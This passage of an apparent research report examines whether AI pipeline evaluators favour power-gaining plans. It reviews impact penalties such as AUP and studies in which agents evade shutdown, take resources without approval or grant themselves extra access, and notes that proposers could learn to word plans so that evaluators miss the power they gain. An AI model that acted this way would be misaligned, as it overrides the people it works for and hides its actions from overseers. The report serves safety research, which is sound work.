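In the procedures that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers, swapping two outcomes' scores also swaps their chances of being chosen. A penalty for power breaks this symmetry because it stays with the same plans when the scores are swapped.

In the earlier example, "plant only", exports and control of vials are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An evaluator that picks the highest-valued outcome chooses to buy the suppliers under four of the six orders. If it subtracts 6 points from the two outcomes that require buying them, "plant only" wins when it is worth 10 and also when it is worth 5, because the best alternative falls from 10 to 4. "Plant only" therefore wins under four of the six orders, and a penalty above 10 would make it win under all six.

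The theorem would apply again if someone added a penalty for power to the criterion and then rearranged the combined scores, but most of those rearrangements would penalise something other than power. The difficulty is in measuring power and choosing the size of the penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known method of this kind is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency* for single agents. They start from the problem that designers often specify a reward badly. A factory robot with a faulty reward might break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards won't repair the equipment. AUP tries to keep the agent able to pursue many other goals, in the hope that this protects its ability to pursue the right one.

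The designer first supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each one the agent learns a Q-value, which is the total discounted reward it could expect if it took a given action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale.

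The scale is usually the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, and λ sets how strict the penalty is.

Suppose the ministry's auxiliary goals are running hospitals, building roads and exporting medicines, each worth 10 points if the ministry does nothing. Buying the suppliers uses up money but helps with exports, so the values become 8, 9 and 16. The penalty is 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the evaluator subtracts 0.67 × 9 / 30, or about 0.2, which would reduce a task reward of 1 to 0.8.

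The formula penalises gains as well as losses because Turner and colleagues wanted people to remain able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, then hiding from that person improves the agent's prospects for almost every auxiliary goal. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. Turner later proved that the AUP penalty is, roughly, at least as large as the expected difference in POWER between acting and doing nothing. AUP therefore penalises gaining power, although it also penalises giving power up.

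The penalty is much smaller for changes that are easy to undo. If an agent can get from one state to another and back within ten steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then at a discount rate of 0.996 no auxiliary value can differ between the two states by more than about 10 points out of a possible 250. A ministry that could quickly resell the vial manufacturer might therefore be penalised little for buying it, even if it did a lot of damage as the owner.

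### What counts as doing nothing

The comparison needs a baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, the penalty includes changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own useful work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

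AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which means that at each step it compares acting with doing nothing from the current state. This can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, and one auxiliary goal rewards it only for staying on. At a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 under that goal. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, even though the agent would lose nearly 250 if it were switched off. To fix this, Turner and colleagues had the agent use a model of its world to simulate doing nothing for several more steps in both cases, and compared the values at the end.

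### Experiments with AUP

Tests of the method used five small grid games. In each game, the agent earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 points if it caused a particular side effect, but it did not observe this loss. It used 30 random auxiliary goals and trained for 6,000 episodes. The table shows which versions got the best available result.

| Method | Crate in corner | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Passing pallet |
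|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without look-ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary learning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

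Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalises losing access to states. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, so they attribute its failures to its own baseline and to its not penalising gains. In the crate game, five random auxiliary goals were enough for AUP. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the game, which removed the agent's ability to do anything else, so the penalty was larger than the reward.

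Turner describes later tests in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building or removing patterns and could damage green patterns that the reward ignored. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a network that compressed each screen into one number.

| Task | Side effects compared with ordinary training | Task reward compared with ordinary training |
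|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a cruder penalty, for any change to the starting screen, caused less damage than the AUP agent in the last two tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random. AUP was also sensitive to its settings. With a high enough λ the agent stopped moving, and four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, though Turner could not explain why.

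These results are good evidence that AUP prevents some kinds of damage in games. They are weaker evidence about power, because most of the side effects involved damage rather than gains for the agent. Only the off-switch game tested whether the agent would give up an advantage, and the agent passed only when it had a perfect model of a very small world.

### How a reward for options leads to interference

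Relative reachability compares how quickly the agent can reach each state with how quickly it could have done so under the baseline. If a state is n steps away now and would have been n′ steps away under the baseline, the penalty is γ^n′ − γ^n, or zero if that is negative. With γ = 0.9, moving a state from two steps away to five gives a penalty of 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22, while moving it from five steps to two gives no penalty. The ministry would therefore be penalised for closing off a site, but not for buying a supplier that brought new projects within reach.

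*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gave a clearer reason to avoid side effects. Someone may later want the agent to do another task in the same place, and an agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. Its method therefore adds a bonus for the agent's average ability to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state.

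This average is very close to POWER, so without a baseline the bonus rewards the agent for gaining power. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a customer will eat a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. Eating the dish would make future tasks that involve it impossible, so the agent takes it off the belt. Similarly, an evaluator that rewarded the ministry's ability to build more plants could favour stopping a competitor from leasing the last good site.

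Turner found the same tension in a model where an assistant learns its true goal only later. Until then, its best strategy balances the average reward across its possible goals against POWER. Turner warns that this strategy may be a bad idea in practice, because the assistant may stop people from correcting it.

To prevent interference, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent credit only for what it could also have done under the baseline. In an environment without randomness, the bonus for a future task is either the agent's current ability to complete it or the ability it would have had under the baseline, whichever is smaller. The customer eats the sushi under the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by saving it for a future task. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in such an environment, an agent that receives only this bonus can't do better than follow the baseline.

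In the sushi game, the agent interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. In the largest of the other games, agents with this estimated bonus caused about one side effect per episode, and an agent with no bonus caused three. A simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state failed whenever the task required an irreversible action, because the agent lost that bonus whatever it did and so had no reason to avoid further damage.

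The methods treat changes in the agent's own options quite differently.

| Method | Fewer options than the baseline | More options than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks without a baseline | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Future tasks with a baseline | Lowers the score | No direct effect |
| Relative reachability | Lowers the score | No direct effect |
| AUP | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |

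A baseline thus removes the extra reward for power, but the ambitious plan would still be 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, which is what made power attractive in the first place. Of the four methods, only AUP applies a penalty that counts against this advantage.

The choice of baseline also matters when a pipeline reviews a plan in stages. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. Unless the agent closes the door, the wind will blow in and break a vase. A stepwise baseline penalises the agent for opening the door but gives it no reason to close it, because once the door is open, the vase breaks by default. Suppose the ministry signs a contract to take over the vial manufacturer in six months unless the ministry cancels. At the next review, letting the purchase go ahead would count as doing nothing, so it would not be penalised.

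Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the actual world with one in which the agent followed the baseline from the start. This brings back the incentive to undo the task, as with the rescued vase, so they suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task's result still holds. They haven't solved the problem of chance events. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a visitor knocks over a vase, the agent should let that happen in those 10 per cent of cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90 per cent. To do both, it would have to know what would have happened under the baseline in each particular case, and nobody knows how to find that out outside a simulation.

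### Whose options count?

All these methods measure what the agent itself can do. Suppose a plan involves persuading the regulator to withdraw a rival's licence. The ministry's ability to run hospitals or build roads hardly changes, so AUP gives the plan a small penalty, although the rival loses almost everything. AUP would penalise the ministry more for learning to make its own vials, even if nobody else lost anything. The ministry could also hand the vial manufacturer to a new body run by another AI system. A measure of the ministry's own options might then show almost no gain.

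In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this criticism of AUP and relative reachability, and propose instead measuring what people can do. Their earlier version of the idea, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also has an AI system increase human power without trying to learn what people want.

The measure has three steps. The system estimates each person's chance of reaching each of many possible goals, given how people behave and what the system itself will do. It then squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. A person who can reach any of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. With only a 50 per cent chance of reaching each goal, the person has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, because squaring favours reliable options. In the last step, the system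 combines the results for different people in a way that gives more weight to those with less power:

total = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−power)).

In the simplest version of the formula, if an official and a rival vaccine maker each have 2 bits of power, the total is 1. Suppose a plan raises the official to 6 bits and cuts the rival to 1. They now have 7 bits between them instead of 4, but the formula's total falls to 0.96. However much power the official gained, the total would stay below 1. An evaluator using this criterion would count the harm to the rival even though the ministry's prompt never mentioned it.

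One objection is that every possible goal counts equally, so the measured power depends on which goals are on the list. If the list included a thousand ways of arranging empty boxes, a person with a warehouse would have about 10 bits of power. This is the Dreamland problem again. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the possible goals from what language models have learned about people, which might exclude most of the trivial ones.

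The measure also depends on a model of how people think and behave, including what they believe about one another. A plan might raise the score by changing people's beliefs or habits, which might not always be good for them.

A more basic objection is that increasing human power is itself a goal, and an AI system with more resources could pursue it more effectively. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to protect both humans and itself from disempowerment, and they list this among its desirable incentives. They also expect the system to accept correction without a separate rule requiring it to. But if its model predicted that people would have less power without the system, the same goal could favour a plan that made the system harder to switch off. An evaluator could reduce this risk by only penalising losses of human power, not rewarding gains. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves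 tests of the approach to a companion paper.

### How large must the charge be?

This report's own extension of the toy model shows why the size of the penalty matters even if the evaluator identifies power-gaining plans perfectly. The evaluator compares one ordinary plan with one power-gaining plan that leaves m outcomes open, and subtracts a penalty c from the power-gaining plan's best score.

Scores are uniform, as before, so the ordinary plan scores below any given number between 0 and 1 with a probability equal to that number. The power-gaining plan's chance of winning is therefore the average of its best score minus c, with negative values counted as zero:

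(1 − c) − (1 − c^(m+1)) / (m + 1).

| Charge | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 36% | 50% |

A penalty of 0.25 removes the advantage of a plan with three open outcomes, but a plan with nine still wins 65 per cent of the time. A penalty set for small gains in power therefore fails for larger ones. Raising the penalty to 0.4 removes the larger plan's advantage, but also makes the evaluator reject many useful plans with a spare site or two. The column for m = 1 shows what happens when the evaluator mistakenly penalises a plan that leaves no extra options open.

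The right penalty also depends on the competing plans. When a plan with nine open outcomes competes against nine ordinary plans, a penalty of only 0.15 cuts its chance of winning from 50 to about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent it would have if one of the ten plans were picked at random.

The penalty could grow with the plan's power. In the contest with one ordinary plan, a penalty of 0.17 for each doubling of the number of open outcomes would keep plans with two, three or nine outcomes from winning more than half the time. But if the evaluator detected only three of the nine outcomes, the largest plan's penalty would be 0.27, and it would win 63 per cent of the time.

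On a known task, the penalty has to exceed the advantage power gives a plan. A five-point penalty cancels the lobbying plan's lead over the modest plan, but the ambitious plan's lead is 15 points. If a harder task gave a modest plan a 5 per cent chance of success and an ambitious one 60 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 55 points.

The usual way of setting the penalty would probably fail on such a task. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent is effective, and Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest bonus for future tasks that still let the agent complete its current one. A ministry that lowered its penalty until some plan had a good chance of success would stop only when the ambitious plan was chosen. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a newer method that builds on AUP but adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, with formal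 guarantees on how often violations occur. Such a guarantee is most useful when violations are frequent enough to count and mild enough to recover from, but buying up an industry may happen only once.

### Charges, limits and justifications

A charge lets a plan pay for power with success, whereas a hard limit does not. Suppose a reviewer rates the power gained by the modest, lobbying and ambitious plans at 0, 2 and 8. Their chances of success are 70, 75 and 85 per cent. The winner depends on the charge for each unit of power:

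| Charge per unit of power | Modest | Lobbying | Ambitious | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 70 | 73 | 77 | Ambitious |
| 2 points | 70 | 71 | 69 | Lobbying |
| 3 points | 70 | 69 | 61 | Modest |

A limit of 5 units excludes the ambitious plan however likely it is to succeed, so the lobbying plan wins. The limit works like the reviewer's veto in the earlier panel. It would still apply on the harder task, where the ministry would have to accept a 5 per cent chance of success or give up. Its weakness is that successive plans can each gain 4.9 units without penalty.

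The order of the two considerations also matters. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) first applies a constraint against harming others, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within it. It contrasts this with a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only within a permitted loss of performance. Under the second method, if the ministry permitted a loss of 5 points from the best plan's 85 per cent, only the ambitious plan would qualify. The modest plan could win only if the ministry permitted a loss of at least 15 points.

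The ministry could also ask the proposer to justify each resource by how it serves the task. This would catch a plan that acquired land for no reason. But every extra step in the ambitious plan makes success more likely, so the whole plan passes if "it helps" counts as a justification.

A stricter rule would allow a resource only if the task had no acceptable chance of success without it. If the ministry accepts 70 per cent, none of the extra steps would be allowed. The reviewer would test this by removing resources, both singly and in groups, and scoring the plan again each time. Testing groups is necessary because, if either of two spare sites would provide the full benefit, removing only one does not change the score. Each site then looks unnecessary, although the ministry may have good reason to keep one.

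The reviewer should also ask for the option that meets the need while gaining the least power. For example, a contract for a fixed number of vials might protect the plant almost as well as buying the manufacturer. Even a proposer with no goals of its own might leave the contract out, because the purchase scores slightly higher on the success criterion.

### Power that the description doesn't show

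In the grid games, agents learned the value of their options over thousands of episodes, and the version of AUP that passed every test also had a perfect model of the game. An evaluator in a pipeline usually has only a written plan. "Sign a framework agreement with the vial supplier" could mean an ordinary order or exclusive control of the region's supply for ten years. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows any scoring function in place of AUP's Q-values, so a language model could in principle supply the ratings, but the penalty would then be only as accurate as the model's interpretation of the plan.

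Training can make this worse. If developers reward the proposer for plans that score well after the penalty, it may learn to write plans that gain less power, or it may learn to describe plans so that the evaluator detects less of the power they gain. Both changes raise the score, so to tell them apart, the ministry would have to compare what the evaluator had predicted for earlier plans with what the ministry actually controlled after they finished.

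*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), a review of impact penalties that predates most of this newer work, found the early results promising for some side effects but concluded that important problems remained. It traced those problems to basic design decisions. A pipeline's designers face similar decisions about what to compare a plan with, whose options to measure and how large to make the penalty.

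### Tasks that need power

Many worthwhile tasks consist partly of gaining power. A vaccine plant lets its owner do things it couldn't do before, so AUP penalises the modest plan as well as the ambitious one. An emergency stockpile is valuable because it keeps options open. If the penalty is high enough, the highest-scoring plan is to do nothing, as the SafeLife agent did when it stopped moving, but doing nothing is a poor standard of safety during an epidemic.

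The ministry could compare each plan with a modest plan for the same task and penalise only the extra power. It would then fully penalise the suppliers, the spare sites and the lobbying, but not the vaccine plant itself. This comparison fits the definition of a power-gaining plan better than a comparison with doing nothing.

But someone has to write the modest plan. Experienced engineers could write one for a vaccine plant. If the proposer wrote it, it might already include power the task doesn't need, such as a few spare sites and a friendly regulator. For something nobody has done before, such as whole-brain emulation, no one knows how much power the task needs, so the evaluator can't tell which part of a plan's power is extra.

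## What has been observed in language models and multi-part systems?

Experiments could show how often real evaluators select plans that gain power, which theorems and toy models can't. But most experiments on language models test what a model writes or does when given its own task, so the results are mainly evidence about proposers and executors, not evaluators. Fewer test which answers or outcomes a model prefers, and very few compare a multi-part system with a single model.

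### What models write

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing to share people's aims, and deception. The model under test answers in text, and another model judges whether the answer contains the behaviour. None of the categories covers lawful acquisition, such as buying a filter company, so the benchmark tests only some of the ways a plan can gain power.

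Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it might make such answers more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The developers trained it first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. Alparslan and colleagues gave the 76 scenarios to 16 of these copies. GPT-4o was the main judge, and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the same answers as a check.

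| Stage of training | Answers that GPT-4o flagged | Labels on which the judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Training on pairs | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The drop from the first row to the last is probably real, at least as judged by GPT-4o. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for two tests, and the body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same tests, but all four are below the usual threshold of 0.05. In the raw counts, 13 scenarios lost their flag between the two stages and 3 gained one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

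Gemini, the second judge, agreed with GPT-4o about 69 per cent of the time on average, but this is weaker support than it appears. In every row of the table, the percentage of answers GPT-4o flagged and the percentage agreement add up to roughly 100, as they would if Gemini flagged almost nothing at any stage. Agreement would then be high for the final model simply because GPT-4o flagged few of its answers. The rise and fall therefore depend mostly on GPT-4o's labels.

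The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5 per cent after fine-tuning to 22.4 per cent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a program that checks maths and code gives a model little direct reward for acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. A developer who trained a proposer on whether factories opened on time would reward such steps more directly, so the result may not apply to the health ministry's pipeline.

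The wording of the prompt can have a larger effect than the stage of training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short instructions to the same scenarios. One told the model to put uninterrupted completion of the task first and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. For Qwen3-30B Instruct, an instruction-trained model, the rate of such behaviour was 81.7 per cent with the first instruction and 2.8 per cent with the second. For the base version, which was not trained to follow instructions, the rate fell only from 60.0 to 25.4 per cent. A ministry could therefore probably reduce the number of power-gaining proposals by forbidding them in the prompt, but a prompt that stresses success above all else could increase them.

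### Are the models just doing as they are told?

When results depend so much on a sentence in the prompt, researchers may have prompted the behaviour they were looking for. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. One of those projects collapsed when the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been prompting the signs they hoped to see.

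Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, criticise researchers for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describing results in exaggerated terms. In one chess study, for example, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might only have been bad ones. They also think some alarming findings about shutdown have the same structure as a case nobody would call a threat to humanity, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert, is then told that another is better, and wavers between the two. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

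InstrumentalEval avoids the first problem because it counts answers across many scenarios, but it still has the second. In one scenario, an AI system is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. The prompt asks it to include any steps that people might not immediately notice, so a model that proposes a hidden step is arguably doing what it was asked. Without a matching prompt that omits this request, nobody can tell how much of the score comes from the request.

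This matters less for a pipeline than for claims about a model's goals, because a proposer that writes power-gaining plans only when the prompt encourages them still gives the evaluator such plans to choose from. But the rates in these tests can't be used to estimate how often a proposer would write such plans for an ordinary request.

### What agents do when a shortcut is available

Two studies from 2026 put single agents in realistic computer environments. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. The agent could scale services back and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

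Ten models each tried every task under eight conditions, three times per condition, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. The conditions supply the sort of controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
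|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but the prompt calls the task critical | 4 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Stressing the importance of the task did not change how often the agents took the shortcut. They almost stopped taking it when it no longer helped, although they still had permission, and they took it most often when nothing else would complete the task. This resembles the earlier prediction for evaluators, that power-gaining plans do best on tasks where modest plans are likely to fail. In most of the cases that were confirmed on review, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

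The match is only suggestive, because each agent chose its own actions and nobody scored complete plans. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the effect of blocking the official route is specific to how these tasks work. Even when that route was blocked, the agents usually didn't take the shortcut. Faced with the same budget gap, one model moved credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An evaluator that scored only success would rank moving the credits higher.

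In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer. Their definition of power-seeking includes acquiring more resources than a task needs, which is close to the definition of a power-gaining plan. For instance, a model that had to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself unrestricted access. Over 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. The method detected power-seeking every time the prompt explicitly asked for it, so the low rates are probably not due to the method missing obvious cases.

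The language models that judged these runs tended to be too strict and flagged actions that were merely unnecessary. Azarm and colleagues revised the instructions to the judges and used human labels to correct the estimates. Anyone who measures power in written plans will probably face the same problem, since it is often unclear what a task requires.

### What evaluators prefer

How an AI model acts as an agent doesn't determine how it scores somebody else's plan, so researchers studying evaluators have to give them alternative plans and record which ones score higher.

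Some early work focused on a model's own wishes. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested preference models, which are evaluators that score answers during training, with generated questions such as how the model thought it could become more powerful. An evaluator that marks down answers expressing a desire for power might still give full marks to a plan to buy the region's vial manufacturer, because the plan expresses no desire.

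MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text-based games, is closer to a suitable test of evaluators because it scores the same actions for the points an agent earns and the power it gains. Researchers can therefore check whether a criterion that counts only points favours actions that gain power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark's measure of power as the sum, over a game, of watts, money, well-being and influence. Adding such different units is rather arbitrary, and the total includes power that an agent may need to achieve the game's goal.

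*Utility Engineering* (2025) rated how much power different outcomes would give an AI system and compared these ratings with how much various language models valued the outcomes. The models' preferences correlated moderately with non-coercive power, to about the same degree in small and large models. Larger models strongly opposed coercive power, the kind that requires physical force. If these preferences affected an evaluator's scores, they would lower the score of a plan to seize a factory much more than that of a plan to buy it. However, the ratings concerned power for an AI system, whereas the vaccine plan gives power to a ministry. The models may also value an outcome for reasons unrelated to the power it brings.

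Evaluators can differ even if they learn from the same human ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten evaluators of this kind, also called reward models, built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. The evaluators scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference persisted when the researchers trained new evaluators on identical data. A ministry's choice of base model might therefore affect how its evaluator scores ambitious plans, but a high score for the word "success" is weak evidence that an evaluator would favour a plan to take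 over suppliers.

The study closest to a test of selection concerns people losing power. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Each severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave higher-than-average approval to those with a moderate or severe risk.

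Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user. So an evaluator can favour answers that could reduce people's control without being instructed to. But users may simply like a confident answer or a message that is ready to send, so the result doesn't show that the model favoured the loss of control itself.

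In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that choosing the best-scoring of several answers can amplify instrumental goals when those goals correlate with answer quality, even if the evaluator has no preference for them. Something similar could happen with plans if the most thorough ones also tended to secure spare sites and buy up suppliers.

### Organisations of AI agents

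*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of cooperating agents with a single agent that used the same underlying model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for situations modelled on real enforcement actions by US agencies, such as a regional bank seeking higher profits. In two others, they wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles from a dataset in which false stories attracted more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

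With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the business proposals, "ethics" meant following Anthropic's published principles for its models, and for the software it meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer cases of sepsis. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal gave the organisations an average of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more often, which raised their scores, but about 78 per cent of the gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

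The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow assignments, and ethical constraints that nobody wrote into an assignment tended to disappear, much as in the earlier case of separate proposers for the site, supplies and regulation. Second, objections did not spread. In the consultancy, agents who raised ethical concerns received no reply, and colleagues then dropped them from later emails. In the software team, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking further.

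A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, narrowed the gap in two of the three settings:

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, the newer model made single agents and organisations equally more careful, so the gap between them didn't change. The researchers found large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but no similar overall gap with two GPT models. Dividing work among agents therefore doesn't always make the result worse, but testing a single agent can miss the cases where it does.

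Unlike the pipelines that Drexler proposed, these organisations had no separate evaluator to rank finished plans. Their members wrote, reviewed and revised one another's work. A low ethics score also isn't a measure of power. Buying the vial and filter firms might pass every ethical test in the study, while misleading customers might fail several without gaining the company much power.

Shen and colleagues also can't tell whether the gap came from the options that were generated or from the choice among them. Organisations tried a wider variety of approaches to the sepsis task than single agents did, so they may have come up with more harmful options, favoured the harmful ones, or both. Someone who sees only the final product can't tell which happened.

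None of these studies tested a system with separate roles for proposing, scoring and carrying out plans. No published study appears to have measured whether evaluators select power-gaining plans more often than proposers write them. The evidence makes it plausible that evaluators sometimes do, but it doesn't show how often or under which criteria.

### How to measure selection lift

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would choose a few hundred tasks, such as building a clinic or launching a product, and have a proposer write ten plans for each. An evaluator would then pick one plan per task. People who didn't know which plans the evaluator had picked would read all the plans and mark the power-gaining ones. If 10 per cent of the proposed plans and 25 per cent of the selected plans were power-gaining, the selection lift would be 25/10 = 2.5.

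Picking plans at random gives a lift of 1 on average, but a small experiment could produce a higher figure by luck. Suppose one in ten of each task's plans is power-gaining. With 20 tasks, random picks would include at least five power-gaining plans about 4 per cent of the time, giving a lift of 2.5 or more. With 200 tasks, random picks would almost never give a lift that high, and a measured lift of 2.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.6.

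The labellers must not know which plans won, because they might examine the winners more closely and be more likely to label them as power-gaining. Even with blind labelling, flagging too many plans is a problem. In the next table, the true lift is 2.5, and the labellers catch every power-gaining plan but also flag some ordinary ones by mistake.

| Ordinary plans with a mistaken flag | Flagged proposals | Flagged selections | Measured lift |
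|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 19% | 32.5% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 28% | 40% | 1.4 |

Mistaken flags make the lift look smaller than it is. Researchers who used a language model to label thousands of plans could estimate the model's error rate from a sample that people had labelled carefully, then correct for it, much as Azarm and colleagues did. They should also report the two shares along with the lift, because a lift of 2.5 could mean a rise from 10 to 25 per cent or from 0.4 to 1 per cent. The shares also limit how large the lift can be. If half the proposals gain power, it can't exceed 2.

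A high lift wouldn't show why the evaluator chose those plans, which might just be longer or better written. Researchers could test this by making two versions of one modest plan, one with an added step to buy the vial manufacturer and one with an equally detailed step that gains nothing, such as a schedule of staff meetings. If both steps raised the score equally, the evaluator would be rewarding detail. Researchers could also make a vial shortage likely in one version of the task and impossible in another. If the evaluator favoured the purchase only when a shortage was likely, it would be responding to the purchase's usefulness, as the agents in *Instrumental Choices* mostly did.

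The experiment needs many criteria, because a result for probability of success may not hold for cost or reversibility. The evaluator should score the same proposals under each criterion, so that any difference in lift comes from the criterion. Some tasks should have unusual goals, such as closing a plant or giving away an agency's assets, because using only tasks about growing businesses would favour plans that gain power from the start. A second round could give the proposer the criterion before it writes, as often happens in practice, to test whether changing the criterion alters the proposals as well as the choice among them.

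Researchers could then vary the number of proposals and task difficulty. If the earlier arguments are right, the lift under a success criterion should be largest on tasks where modest plans usually fail. Under a cost criterion, plans that buy firms should have a lift below 1, while plans that remove an expensive rule could have a lift above 1. The labellers would therefore have to record the three kinds of power-gaining step separately.

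Selection lift measures only the step from proposal to choice. To test a whole pipeline, researchers would have an executor carry out the selected plans in a simulated economy and record what the system controlled at the end. For comparison, a single agent with the same model, tools and number of draft plans would do the same tasks. Because small gains can add up, the simulation would need to run several tasks in a row and let each plan use whatever earlier plans had acquired.
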